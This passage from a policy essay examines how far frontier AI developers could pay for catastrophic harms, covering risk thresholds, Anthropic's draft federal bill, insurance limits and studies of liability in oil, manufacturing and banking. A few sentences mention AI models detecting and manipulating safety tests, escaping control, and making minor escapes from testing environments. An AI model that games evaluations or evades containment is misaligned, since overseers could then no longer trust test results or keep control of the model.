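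New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn in damage. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum for deaths or damage. It presumes that a model can pose such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

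These definitions determine which dangers or models a law covers, but they don't limit how likely a disaster can be. California uses the same figure of 50 people as the British regulator, though it counts serious injuries as well as deaths and sets no limit on annual probability. The EU's code of practice asks developers to set and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk, so the law can require a developer to have a risk tolerance without specifying what it should be.

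The federal government was also intervening without a public limit. ARI reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". Developers cannot plan for a limit they do not know, and the public cannot tell whether the government is applying it consistently.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would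 have to persuade a federal court.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a proposal in which evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the evaluators stayed independent.

Critics mainly objected that the power to block a model would be hard to use. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim also argued that the draft could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The draft would not require evaluators to have licences, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would also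 override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The requirement that a danger be imminent could exclude some of the worst risks. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause $1.1bn of damage next week, while another has a 1% annual chance of causing a $2,000bn disaster. The second model's expected harm is much larger, at $20bn a year, but a court might not call the danger imminent. The court could not use a threshold for the size of harm to decide how to compare the two.

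Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came from California law and would not free developers from liability. He accepted that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and promised to revise the language on state laws. On blocking models, he said courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency but should apply a meaningful standard, because the government could abuse the power.

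In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He also thinks the thresholds are too high, although he accepts that they were always a compromise between safety advocates and industry.

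The case for blocking first is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible and a short delay does little harm. The government could still use the threat of a long suspension to punish a company for political reasons. A prompt hearing after the suspension would reduce that danger without keeping the model available until the government won in court.

### Whether anyone can enforce a numerical limit

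A regulator could not verify from experience that the yearly chance of an accident was below a limit such as 1 in 100,000. Even if conditions never changed, it would need about 300,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident. Dam engineers can study floods and the strength of each component, but AI developers don't yet have comparable methods for predicting how a new model will behave.

Even a careful estimate may leave a wide range of probabilities. Suppose experts think annual chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally plausible. The average is about 1 in 2,000, almost entirely because of the pessimistic estimate. A developer could pass or fail depending on whether the regulator used the average or the optimistic figure. The Corps of Engineers' software shows the average, the median and a 90% confidence interval alongside the limit. A regulator could similarly decide in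 advance how much uncertainty it will accept, and require the developer to show that even a cautious estimate is below the limit.

Developers would also have a reason to produce favourable estimates. If three evaluators put the chance at 1 in 20,000, 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 200,000, a developer that could choose among them would pick the lowest estimate and pass a limit of 1 in 100,000. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself. Preventing the models from distorting the evidence would be harder. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and its August report lists awareness of testing among the limitations of its analysis.

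A limit on each model would let the total risk rise with the number of models. If five developers each had 20 models that just met a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined annual chance of disaster could be about 1 in 1,000. A limit on each company would stop a developer from multiplying its allowance by releasing more models, but the total would still rise as new companies entered the market. To control the total, the regulator would have to divide an industry-wide allowance among the developers and decide whether a newcomer should get part of it.

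Companies might also treat a limit as permission to take any risk below it. British regulators address this by requiring companies to reduce even tolerable risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In the $2,000bn example, a developer that met a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still have to halve the risk if it could do so for $0.69bn a year, since that would prevent $1bn of expected harm.

Despite the uncertainty, someone must still choose how much risk to accept. A developer that releases a model without stating the probability of disaster still exposes the public to that risk, and a regulator that won't state a probability still has to approve or block the release. Publishing a number would let people challenge the choice, even if the estimate behind it were poor. But if neither the developer nor the regulator could defend the estimate, a rule requiring specific safeguards would be easier to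 enforce than a numerical limit. An inspector can check whether a company has installed a monitoring system, but not whether its annual chance of disaster is 1 in 90,000 or 1 in 110,000.

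## How much an AI developer could pay after a catastrophe

Limited liability would matter less if AI developers could pay for any accident they were likely to cause. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), but victims could not collect that much. If a disaster destroyed the business, they would compete with other creditors for roughly $240bn of cash.

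### Insurance

Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Anthropic's policy limits do not appear to be public. If Trout is right that insurers would not sell a frontier developer much more than $500m of catastrophe cover, insurance would add only about 0.2% to Anthropic's cash.

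Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement with authors. The claims from a catastrophe would be far larger.

OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks in 2025, arranged with help from the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, and no later figure appears to be public. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that insurers would not fully cover. Victims would then depend on the same cash the companies spend on computing power.

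### Cash and competing claims

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists $122bn of cash and short-term investments in Anthropic's October filing. Mowshowitz read the same filing as showing $131bn on hand. In November, Anthropic received about $91.6bn from its public share sale and $26.0bn from a private sale to seven technology companies, before costs (Anthropic, 2026). Adding these proceeds to the lower cash figure gives about $240bn.

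| Layer | Amount | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Not public, perhaps up to $0.5bn | The policy limit, if the policy covers the accident |
| Cash before the share sale | $122bn | A share, alongside other creditors |
| Cash from the share sale | $118bn | The same |
| Equipment, models and code | Unknown | Whatever a buyer would pay after the accident |
| Rest of the market value | About $1,260bn | Only what survives the accident |

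Anthropic owns little equipment for a company of its size. It mostly rents its data centres, though it has started to buy some of its own chips. Tully reports that it spent $482m on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. A rival might pay a lot for its models, but probably not for one that had just caused a catastrophe.

The company's accounts also show a $104bn loss for the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), but very little of that was cash leaving the company. Most of the $80bn lost by June came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the holders can exchange for shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice, so their holders should not be competing with accident victims for the cash.

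An AI developer could still owe its suppliers large sums after a catastrophe. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4bn, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The payments are spread over about two decades and average some $45bn a year, or $11bn a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0bn was more than enough to cover that average, but a disaster that drove customers away would leave it paying for data centres it no longer needed.

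In bankruptcy, Anthropic could abandon these contracts, and the suppliers would join the victims as general creditors, claiming for their losses. They would have to subtract what they could earn by renting the capacity to someone else, so they might claim much less than the contract price. Tully counts $630bn of computing deals in the October filing, of which 70%, or $441bn, are non-cancellable. The table shows what victims would collect from $240bn if suppliers claimed nothing, a fifth of the $441bn, or all of it. It ignores legal costs and any secured lenders.

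| Harm to victims | No supplier claims | Suppliers claim $88bn | Suppliers claim $441bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $100bn | $100bn | $44bn |
| $300bn | $240bn | $186bn | $97bn |
| $1,000bn | $240bn | $221bn | $167bn |
| $10,000bn | $240bn | $238bn | $230bn |

W, the company's payable assets, is therefore less fixed than the earlier examples assumed. Suppliers' claims matter most after a moderate accident that ruins the business, because after a vast one the victims' claims are so much larger that victims receive nearly all the assets.

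Some customers could also have claims against the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses without limit. A hospital sued over an AI error, for example, might be able to recover its losses from a developer that had made such a promise.

### Why market value is a poor guide

Stan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by as much as 34% on their first day of trading and closed 17% up. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at one point. Victims of a catastrophe could have collected no more at that moment than when the market opened, because the price rose on investors' changed expectations of profits that Anthropic might earn many years later.

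A catastrophe could erase those profits if customers left, a government banned the company's models, or years of lawsuits drove away its engineers. But some of the business could survive, and victims could then benefit from its value. Creditors can sell a bankrupt company as a working business or take shares in it. When the Californian utility PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020, a trust for wildfire victims received about 22% of its shares as well as cash. But PG&E's customers could hardly buy their electricity elsewhere, while many of Anthropic's could switch to another model within days.

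If only the cash survived, the creditors would have $240bn. If a quarter of the other $1,260bn survived, they would have about $555bn, and if half survived, $870bn. The fraction that survives depends on why the accident happened, so nobody can read it from a balance sheet. Investors would be more likely to forgive a stolen password than a flaw that the developer could not find or remove.

Anthropic could not count on raising the rest from investors. Suppose it owed victims $1,000bn and had $240bn. If investors put in another $100bn, the victims would be entitled to all of it and the new shares would still be worthless. Before putting in any money, investors would need a settlement that limited the damages.

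Future earnings would not cover the shortfall quickly either. Tully calculates that Anthropic generated about $3.45bn of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, in the first half of 2026. At that rate, generating $1,000bn would take about 145 years. The company is growing fast, but a catastrophe would put that growth in doubt.

An AI developer's owners could lose the company's whole market value in a catastrophe, but they could lose most of it in a much smaller accident. If $50bn of harm were enough to get Anthropic's models permanently banned, any further harm would cost its shareholders little.

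### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI is worth about $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It is a private company and does not publish full accounts. In February, it announced $110bn of new investment (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). If OpenAI had received all of this money and the $11bn that Deutscher reports, and had spent none of it, it would have $121bn from the two, about a tenth of its valuation and half of Anthropic's cash. Its actual cash could be higher or lower, because OpenAI already had other money and spends heavily on computing.

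Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, is in a much stronger position. At the end of 2025 it had about $127bn in cash and marketable securities, less than Anthropic has now, but its equity was more than $400bn and it had earned about $132bn that year. Most of its profit comes from advertising, which might continue after an AI accident.

Whether victims could reach that money would depend on which company in the group a court held responsible. A parent is a shareholder, so it does not normally have to pay damages that its subsidiary owes. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant in Michigan that a subsidiary had owned, the US Supreme Court held that ownership and ordinary supervision of the subsidiary did not make its parent liable. A parent could be liable if it had abused the separation between the companies, for example to commit fraud,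 or if it had run the plant's polluting operations itself.

British courts have been more willing to consider what a parent company promises. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, the British parent of a copper mine that they said had polluted their water. Vedanta had published environmental standards for the whole group and said it made sure its subsidiaries followed them. By similar reasoning, a technology group whose head office approves its AI subsidiary's releases could find it hard to deny responsibility for one that goes wrong.

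Victims of a catastrophe caused by Gemini, Google's family of AI models, might not need to sue Google's parent, Alphabet. Google sells the models and earns most of the group's revenue, so a judgment against Google would reach much of the group's wealth. The rule on parent companies' liability would matter more if Alphabet moved its most dangerous research into a separate company with few assets. The rule would also give Alphabet a perverse incentive to supervise that company less closely, since close supervision could make Alphabet liable.

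Google, along with Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, also bought some of the Anthropic shares sold privately in November. Limited liability protects these investors, however rich they are. A rule that made controlling shareholders pay would probably not apply to them, because their shares don't normally carry votes.

### Who paid after three industrial disasters

| Disaster | Approximate cost | Who paid | How long it took |
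|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $65bn to BP, by its 2018 estimate | BP, with some money from partners and contractors | Instalments into the early 2030s |
| Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, 2013 | A C$450m settlement, plus public spending on the clean-up | Mostly other companies, and taxpayers | Two years to approve the settlement |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥23.4 trillion (about $160bn), by a 2023 official estimate | The plant's operator, using money advanced by the state, and other power companies | Dismantling the plant could last until 2051 |

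BP was worth about $190bn before an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Its shares lost more than half their value within ten weeks. BP suspended its dividend, sold about $38bn of assets and agreed to put $20bn into a fund for claims. American law would have capped its liability for economic and environmental damage at $75m, not counting clean-up costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules, but BP said it would not rely on the cap. A 2015 settlement with the federal government and five states let it pay $20.8bn in instalments over up to 18 years.

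BP could survive because the spill did not stop its other wells from producing oil. Alphabet could likewise rely on its advertising income. If it paid victims $132bn a year for 18 years, the payments would be worth about $1.5 trillion at the outset, assuming 5% interest. A developer that sells only AI models has less secure income, since one defect might force it to withdraw them all.

The railway responsible for the Lac-Mégantic disaster had no such income. One of its trains, loaded with crude oil, rolled downhill into the Quebec town and derailed, killing 47 people. The company had C$25m of liability insurance and sought bankruptcy protection a month later. A buyer paid about US$14m for the railway. About 25 other companies, including oil suppliers and the owners of tank cars, paid into a settlement in return for an end to the lawsuits against them. Canadian Pacific, which had carried the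 oil earlier in its journey, refused to contribute, and a Quebec court rejected the claims against it in 2022.

Victims of an AI disaster might likewise pursue cloud providers, chip makers or the businesses that used the model. Some of these companies could pay far more than the developer, which would help the victims but would not give the developer any more to lose. After Lac-Mégantic, Canada required railways that carry the most dangerous goods to have up to C$1bn of insurance themselves.

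The Fukushima plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese law gave TEPCO unlimited liability but required only ¥120bn of insurance or other security for each site, about 0.5% of the eventual cost estimate. Bankruptcy would have been awkward for the government, because TEPCO supplied Tokyo's electricity and its bondholders would have been paid before the evacuees. The state created a body to advance the compensation, and in 2012 it bought control of TEPCO for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the advances over decades, partly through electricity bills. TEPCO's shareholders lost most, but not all, of their investment.

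A government might rescue an AI developer for similar reasons if its hospitals or armed forces depended on the company's models. Victims would then be more likely to be compensated, and taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

### Which accidents a trillion-dollar company could pay for

Suppose each death counts as a loss of $13m, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses when deciding whether safety measures are worth their cost. The loss from about 115,000 deaths would then equal Anthropic's market value of $1.5 trillion, and the loss from about 18,500 would equal its cash.

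In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the losses from a major cyberattack. In their scenario, hackers disrupt a system that banks use for payments, and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is an average of three versions of the scenario, the worst of which costs $16 trillion.

| Harm | Size | Share covered by $240bn of cash | Share covered by $1,500bn |
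|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017, by a White House estimate | $10bn | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of Deepwater Horizon to BP | $65bn | 100% | 100% |
| 115,000 deaths at $13m each | $1,500bn | 16% | 100% |
| Payments cyberattack, Lloyd's scenario | $3,500bn | 7% | 43% |
| COVID-19 in the United States, by the estimate cited earlier | $16,000bn | 1.5% | 9% |

Courts could award much less. Damages for a death usually depend on lost earnings and the effect on relatives, and often come to less than $13m. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims from businesses that lost income but suffered no injury or property damage, which would exclude much of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario. A developer might therefore pay every judgment against it and remain solvent while most of the harm went uncompensated.

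If courts awarded the full amount, Anthropic could probably pay for an accident costing tens of billions of dollars, as BP did. At $100bn it would still have enough cash, but victims might not be paid in full if customers left and suppliers made large claims. Between about $240bn and $1,500bn, payment would depend on how much of the business survived. Above that, Anthropic could not pay in full even if its share price did not fall. Alphabet could pay more by drawing on its other profits over many years, but it could not come close to covering a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 either.

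Better disclosure would narrow the uncertainty in the middle of this range. Developers could publish the limits and exclusions of their insurance policies, the size of any secured debts, and what they would owe suppliers for ending contracts early. Corporate groups could state which subsidiary trains and releases each model and what assets that subsidiary holds. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts if it goes ahead with its planned listing. Regulators could also ask each developer to estimate what its business would be worth if it had to withdraw its main models for a year, since that estimate would be a better guide to its ability to pay than its share price.

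## Whether companies change their conduct when they bear more of the loss

The case for extended liability and compulsory insurance depends on companies taking more care when they have more to lose. Economists have tested this by studying oil producers, factories and banks whose liability changed and comparing them with similar companies whose liability stayed the same.

A company that bears more of the loss could take more care, do less of the dangerous work, or pass the work to someone who could not pay for an accident. Suppose a company runs ten plants, each with a 1% annual chance of an accident.

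| Response | Accidents at the company | Accidents in society |
|---|---|---|
| No change | One every 10 years | One every 10 years |
| Halves the risk at each plant | One every 20 years | One every 20 years |
| Closes five plants | One every 20 years | One every 20 years, if no competitor replaces the output |
| Sells five plants to a company with no assets | One every 20 years | At least one every 10 years |

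A researcher who looked only at the company's accident record could not tell the last three rows apart.

### Oil and gas producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it does not leak. Operators that go bankrupt leave orphan wells, which stay open until the state plugs them. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to post a bond, a guarantee that pays the state if the operator doesn't clean up. A bond for all of an operator's wells ranged from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for 100 or more. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

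In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to test the judgment-proof problem. Operators had to post the bond when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare operators that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them.

Many of these companies were tiny. A fifth of them earned less than about $27,000 a year, Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*. He estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, mostly by putting groundwater at risk, but warns that this figure rests on strong assumptions. The table gives his main results.

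| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry | 16.5% in the year before the bonds, 28.3% in the year they took effect |
| Largest fifth of operators leaving the industry | 7.0% before, 7.1% in the year the bonds took effect |
| Output of the smallest 80% of operators | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells left by departing operators | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
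| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% after allowing for trends in Louisiana |

Small operators clearly responded to the law, while large ones hardly changed. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from greater care, because the small operators with the worst environmental records left the industry, according to the American Economic Association. Their exit alone could explain a lot of the improvement. Suppose 90 operators commit one violation each per decade and another ten commit 11 each, for an average of two. If five of the worst operators leave and the rest behave as before, the average drops by 24%.

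The blowout figures have the same problem. About half of the state's records did not reliably identify the operator, so Boomhower had to use totals for the whole state. Some careful operators may also have left because they could not get a bond at a reasonable price. An operator that no insurer will cover has to deposit the full amount in cash.

In the year the law took effect, 12.8% of the more productive leases held by the smallest 60% of operators changed hands, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Larger operators with better records took over most of the production, so the law did not push wells towards companies that could not pay.

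For ordinary accidents, a frontier AI developer resembles the large operators, which could already pay for the damage they were likely to do. For an accident on the scale of COVID-19, even a developer with $240bn would be less able to pay for the damage than most of the small operators were for theirs. But the Texas bonds changed behaviour because they were large compared with what small operators had to lose. The $2bn policy that Trout proposes would add less than 1% to what that developer has at stake, so the Texas results give little reason to expect the money alone to make it more careful.

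### Factories after the Bestfoods ruling

The US Supreme Court's 1998 Bestfoods decision allowed researchers to test the reverse case, in which some companies suddenly bore less of the loss. American law makes polluters clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43m for the most serious ones. Before the decision, federal courts in some regions made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions already protected most parents, and Bestfoods extended much the same protection nationwide.

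*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at subsidiaries of listed companies.

Other results suggest that the ruling caused this increase. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision, did not increase their releases. The clean-up law is mainly about contaminated ground, and neither air nor water pollution changed measurably. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, whose parents had been the most likely to have to pay for the clean-up. Investors seem to have understood that the ruling could benefit parent companies, because those with many affected plants gained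 about 1% in value around the date of the court hearing. They did not gain again when the court announced its decision, perhaps because the hearing had already made the outcome fairly clear.

Akey and Appel can also distinguish changes in care from changes in activity better than Boomhower can. They found no detectable change in output or employment, but the affected plants became 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution. The companies seem to have taken less care while producing about as much as before. Output probably stayed about the same because much pollution-reducing equipment is a fixed cost, so spending less on it does not make each additional unit cheaper to produce.

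The ruling affected a parent only if its subsidiary became insolvent, and the ordinary rules on handling toxic waste stayed in force. The increase of 5–9%, which may look small for a theory that predicts large differences in care, therefore does not show how companies would respond if they went from paying for almost none of the harm to paying for all of it.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. About 85% of the observations recorded no ground pollution, so the estimate depends partly on how researchers treat zeros, though Akey and Appel report similar results with another method. Plants measured their own emissions, and the government could fine them for false reports but not for high figures. The plants that later gained protection had also already been doing somewhat more than the others to reduce pollution.

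This evidence is more relevant to large AI companies than the Texas evidence is, because many of the parent companies were large listed groups. It applies most directly to a company like Alphabet, which could put its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. The increase in pollution was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as the option argument implies. Many executives at AI companies hold shares or options too. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the groups of companies also differed in other ways.

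### Passing the hazard to someone who cannot pay

Some workplace exposures cause disease only decades later, which gives companies time to move their assets out of reach. A manufacturer can also stop doing the dangerous stage of production itself and buy the part from a small, separate company. By the time workers fall ill, the small company may have little money or no longer exist. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in the number of small companies entering different American industries between 1967 and 1980. In a chapter based on the same research, they link changes in liability law in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky industries.

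This evidence is indirect, because small companies can enter an industry for many reasons. For example, Congress passed a major workplace safety law in 1970, which could have affected large and small employers differently at about the same time. The argument would be stronger if researchers had followed particular hazards from one owner to the next.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to companies with low revenue. According to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than wells that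 had not been sold. When a large company sold such a well to a small one, it was about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept.

Some of these sales have a more innocent explanation. A small company with low costs can sometimes keep a poor well going when a large company would close it, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. The wells that companies sell may also differ from those they keep in ways the data don't capture. But lower costs don't explain why a buyer would leave a well unplugged after it stops producing.

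In Texas in 2002, wells moved from small companies to larger ones, but over the longer period and across the four states, cheap wells tended to move the other way. This may be because the new bond forced small operators to show they could pay something, but was too small to remove the advantage of selling to them. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells might not pay for plugging even one.

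AI developers could move a hazard to another company more easily than an oil company can, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A developer could license a dangerous model to a company with few assets, or pay a contractor to run its riskiest experiments. A law that held only the model's operator liable would encourage this. Lawmakers could discourage it by keeping the original developer liable as well, or by requiring anyone who takes over a dangerous model to carry the same insurance.

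### Bank shareholders who owed more than their investment

For decades, the owners of most American banks did not have full limited liability. Under a rule called double liability, shareholders of a failed bank that could not repay its depositors lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, the amount printed on the certificate. Someone with a $100 share could owe another $100. The rule covered all national banks from the 1860s, and by 1930 it also covered state banks in 34 states. Senator John Sherman said it would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations".

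Suppose a bank has $90m of deposits and shareholders who paid in $10m. If its assets fall from $100m to $75m, the depositors are $15m short. Under ordinary limited liability, they bear all of that loss. Under double liability, the shareholders owe them up to another $10m, leaving a loss of $5m. Investors knew in advance the most they could owe under this rule, unlike under the unlimited liability that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed.

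*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state banks during the Great Depression, matching banks in states with limited liability to banks of similar size in neighbouring states with double liability. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble, which included closing, being taken over or needing emergency capital. The extra payments shareholders owed under double liability became available only after a bank had failed, so they could not have kept it open. The difference therefore had to come from how people behaved before the failure.

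Those people may have been the depositors rather than the bankers. In 1928, the banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than the others. They may have made riskier loans, which would not show in their accounts, or gambled after their first losses. Depositors may also have withdrawn their money sooner because they had less protection, and a run can destroy even a fairly careful bank.

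Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, give this second explanation more weight. They compared state banks in New York, which had double liability, with state banks in New Jersey, which did not. To allow for local conditions, they used national banks, which had double liability in both states. They found no significant difference in how much cash or equity the banks held before the Depression. During the Depression, banks with limited liability lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months. Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability made shareholders more cautious but depositors less watchful, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Cash and equity are only rough measures of risk, though, because a bank with plenty of both can still make bad loans.

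Earlier research is just as divided. The table gives four results as Aldunate and colleagues summarise them.

| Researchers | Banks | Result where liability was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Esty | 84 listed state banks, early 20th century | More volatile assets and share prices |
| Grossman | State-level data, 1892–1930 | More failures in normal times but fewer in crises |
| Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran | New England banks in the 1870s | Riskier loans, and larger losses after the Panic of 1873 |
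| Goodspeed | Banks before 1863 | More failures in the Panic of 1837, no clear difference in calmer years |

Grossman's results suggest that extra liability may stop working in a severe crisis, but Goodspeed found the clearest benefit in crises, as did Aldunate and colleagues. Extra liability could weaken in a crisis because shareholders may already have lost the wealth they would pay with. In the Depression, many shareholders who were billed were already in financial trouble and had played no part in running the bank. Their resentment helped end extra liability after 1933, when the government began insuring deposits instead.

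Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran's result is the closest to LoPucki's proposal for AI because it concerns the liability of the people who ran the banks. It supports his view that liability works better when it falls on whoever makes the decisions. The managers of a small 19th-century bank might have been able to pay a useful share of its losses, but hardly anyone could do so after a trillion-dollar accident.

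The banks also give us a rough check on the model of care. In the $2,000bn example, doubling the owners' stake from $200bn to $400bn would double spending on care to about $1.4bn and halve the annual chance of disaster to 0.25%. The banks with double liability were only about 22% less likely to get into trouble than those without it. This difference is a reason not to rely on the model's exact proportions, although the test isn't a fair one, because many banks would have failed in the Depression however careful they had been.

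The depositors' response probably matters less for AI. Depositors who felt unprotected could take their money elsewhere, so protecting them removed a check on the bank. People who might be harmed by an AI accident usually have no such power, so promising to compensate them would not make developers less careful in the same way. Developers' business customers are more like depositors. If they knew someone else would cover their losses, they might worry less about a model's safety.

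### From frequent harms to rare disasters

Researchers could measure these effects because the harm was common. Blowouts are the closest thing to a disaster in the Texas data, and the state recorded 533 of them between 1990 and early 2014. AI catastrophes would be far too rare to study in this way. If five developers each had a 0.5% annual chance of causing one, a century of records would contain an average of 2.5 disasters, or 1.25 if extra liability halved the chance. That would be too few to tell whether the extra liability had reduced the risk.

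Researchers would have to study events more frequent than catastrophes, such as failed safety tests or minor escapes from a testing environment. Fewer of these incidents would be encouraging, but a company can reduce the failures that others count without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The Texas operators could do this less easily, because an unplugged well is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent.

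Factory owners and oil companies also knew how to reduce their risks, because engineers had been plugging wells and improving chemical processes for decades. A company that wanted to take more care could pay for it. AI developers do not yet know how to make a very capable model reliably safe. If extra spending on safety achieves little, a developer facing a larger bill can reduce its risk mainly by delaying projects, cancelling them or moving them elsewhere.

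The costs of care may also differ between factories and AI developers. Akey and Appel found that factories cut pollution controls without changing their output, which makes sense if those controls are mostly fixed costs. Some AI safety work is also a fixed cost, such as research that a developer can apply to every later model. But the monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026 raised its computing costs by about a fifth, and that kind of cost grows with use. Making developers pay for more of the harm could therefore reduce how much AI they supply, even if they respond mainly by taking more care.

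### An experiment that could settle the question for AI

Researchers would learn less from a ruling like Bestfoods if it applied to AI developers. A factory operates under the law of the place where it is located, but a developer usually releases the same model across the country. If one state's courts became stricter, the developer would probably change the model everywhere or nowhere, so researchers would have no unaffected group to compare it with.

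A better experiment would copy the staggered start of the Texas law. The government would require frontier developers to have far more cover against catastrophes, and a lottery would decide who had to get it first. Outside evaluators would give every developer's models the same unannounced tests before and after, and would record release dates, safety spending and any transfer of models or staff to other companies. If the developers with more cover did better on the tests and released models at the same pace, they would be taking more care. Fewer or later releases would point to less activity, and a rise in licensing to companies with few assets would suggest that developers were moving the hazard to those companies.

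The small number of developers would limit what anyone could conclude. If the lottery picked three of six developers, there would be 20 possible selections, so even if the rule had no effect, there would be a 1-in-20 chance that the three selected improved more than all the others. Testing many models from each developer would make the measurements more precise but would not increase the number of companies making independent decisions.

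Competition would complicate the comparison too. Developers covered by the rule might take less care in order to keep up with rivals that had no such costs, which would hide some of the rule's benefit. Developers not covered might take advantage of the others' caution by moving faster, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

The size of the requirement should also vary, for example between $2bn and $100bn, with the government covering whatever private insurers would not. If developers became more careful at $100bn but not at $2bn, their shortage of assets would look like an important part of the problem. If neither amount made a difference until every competitor had to meet the same requirement, Trout would have good evidence for his view that competition matters more.
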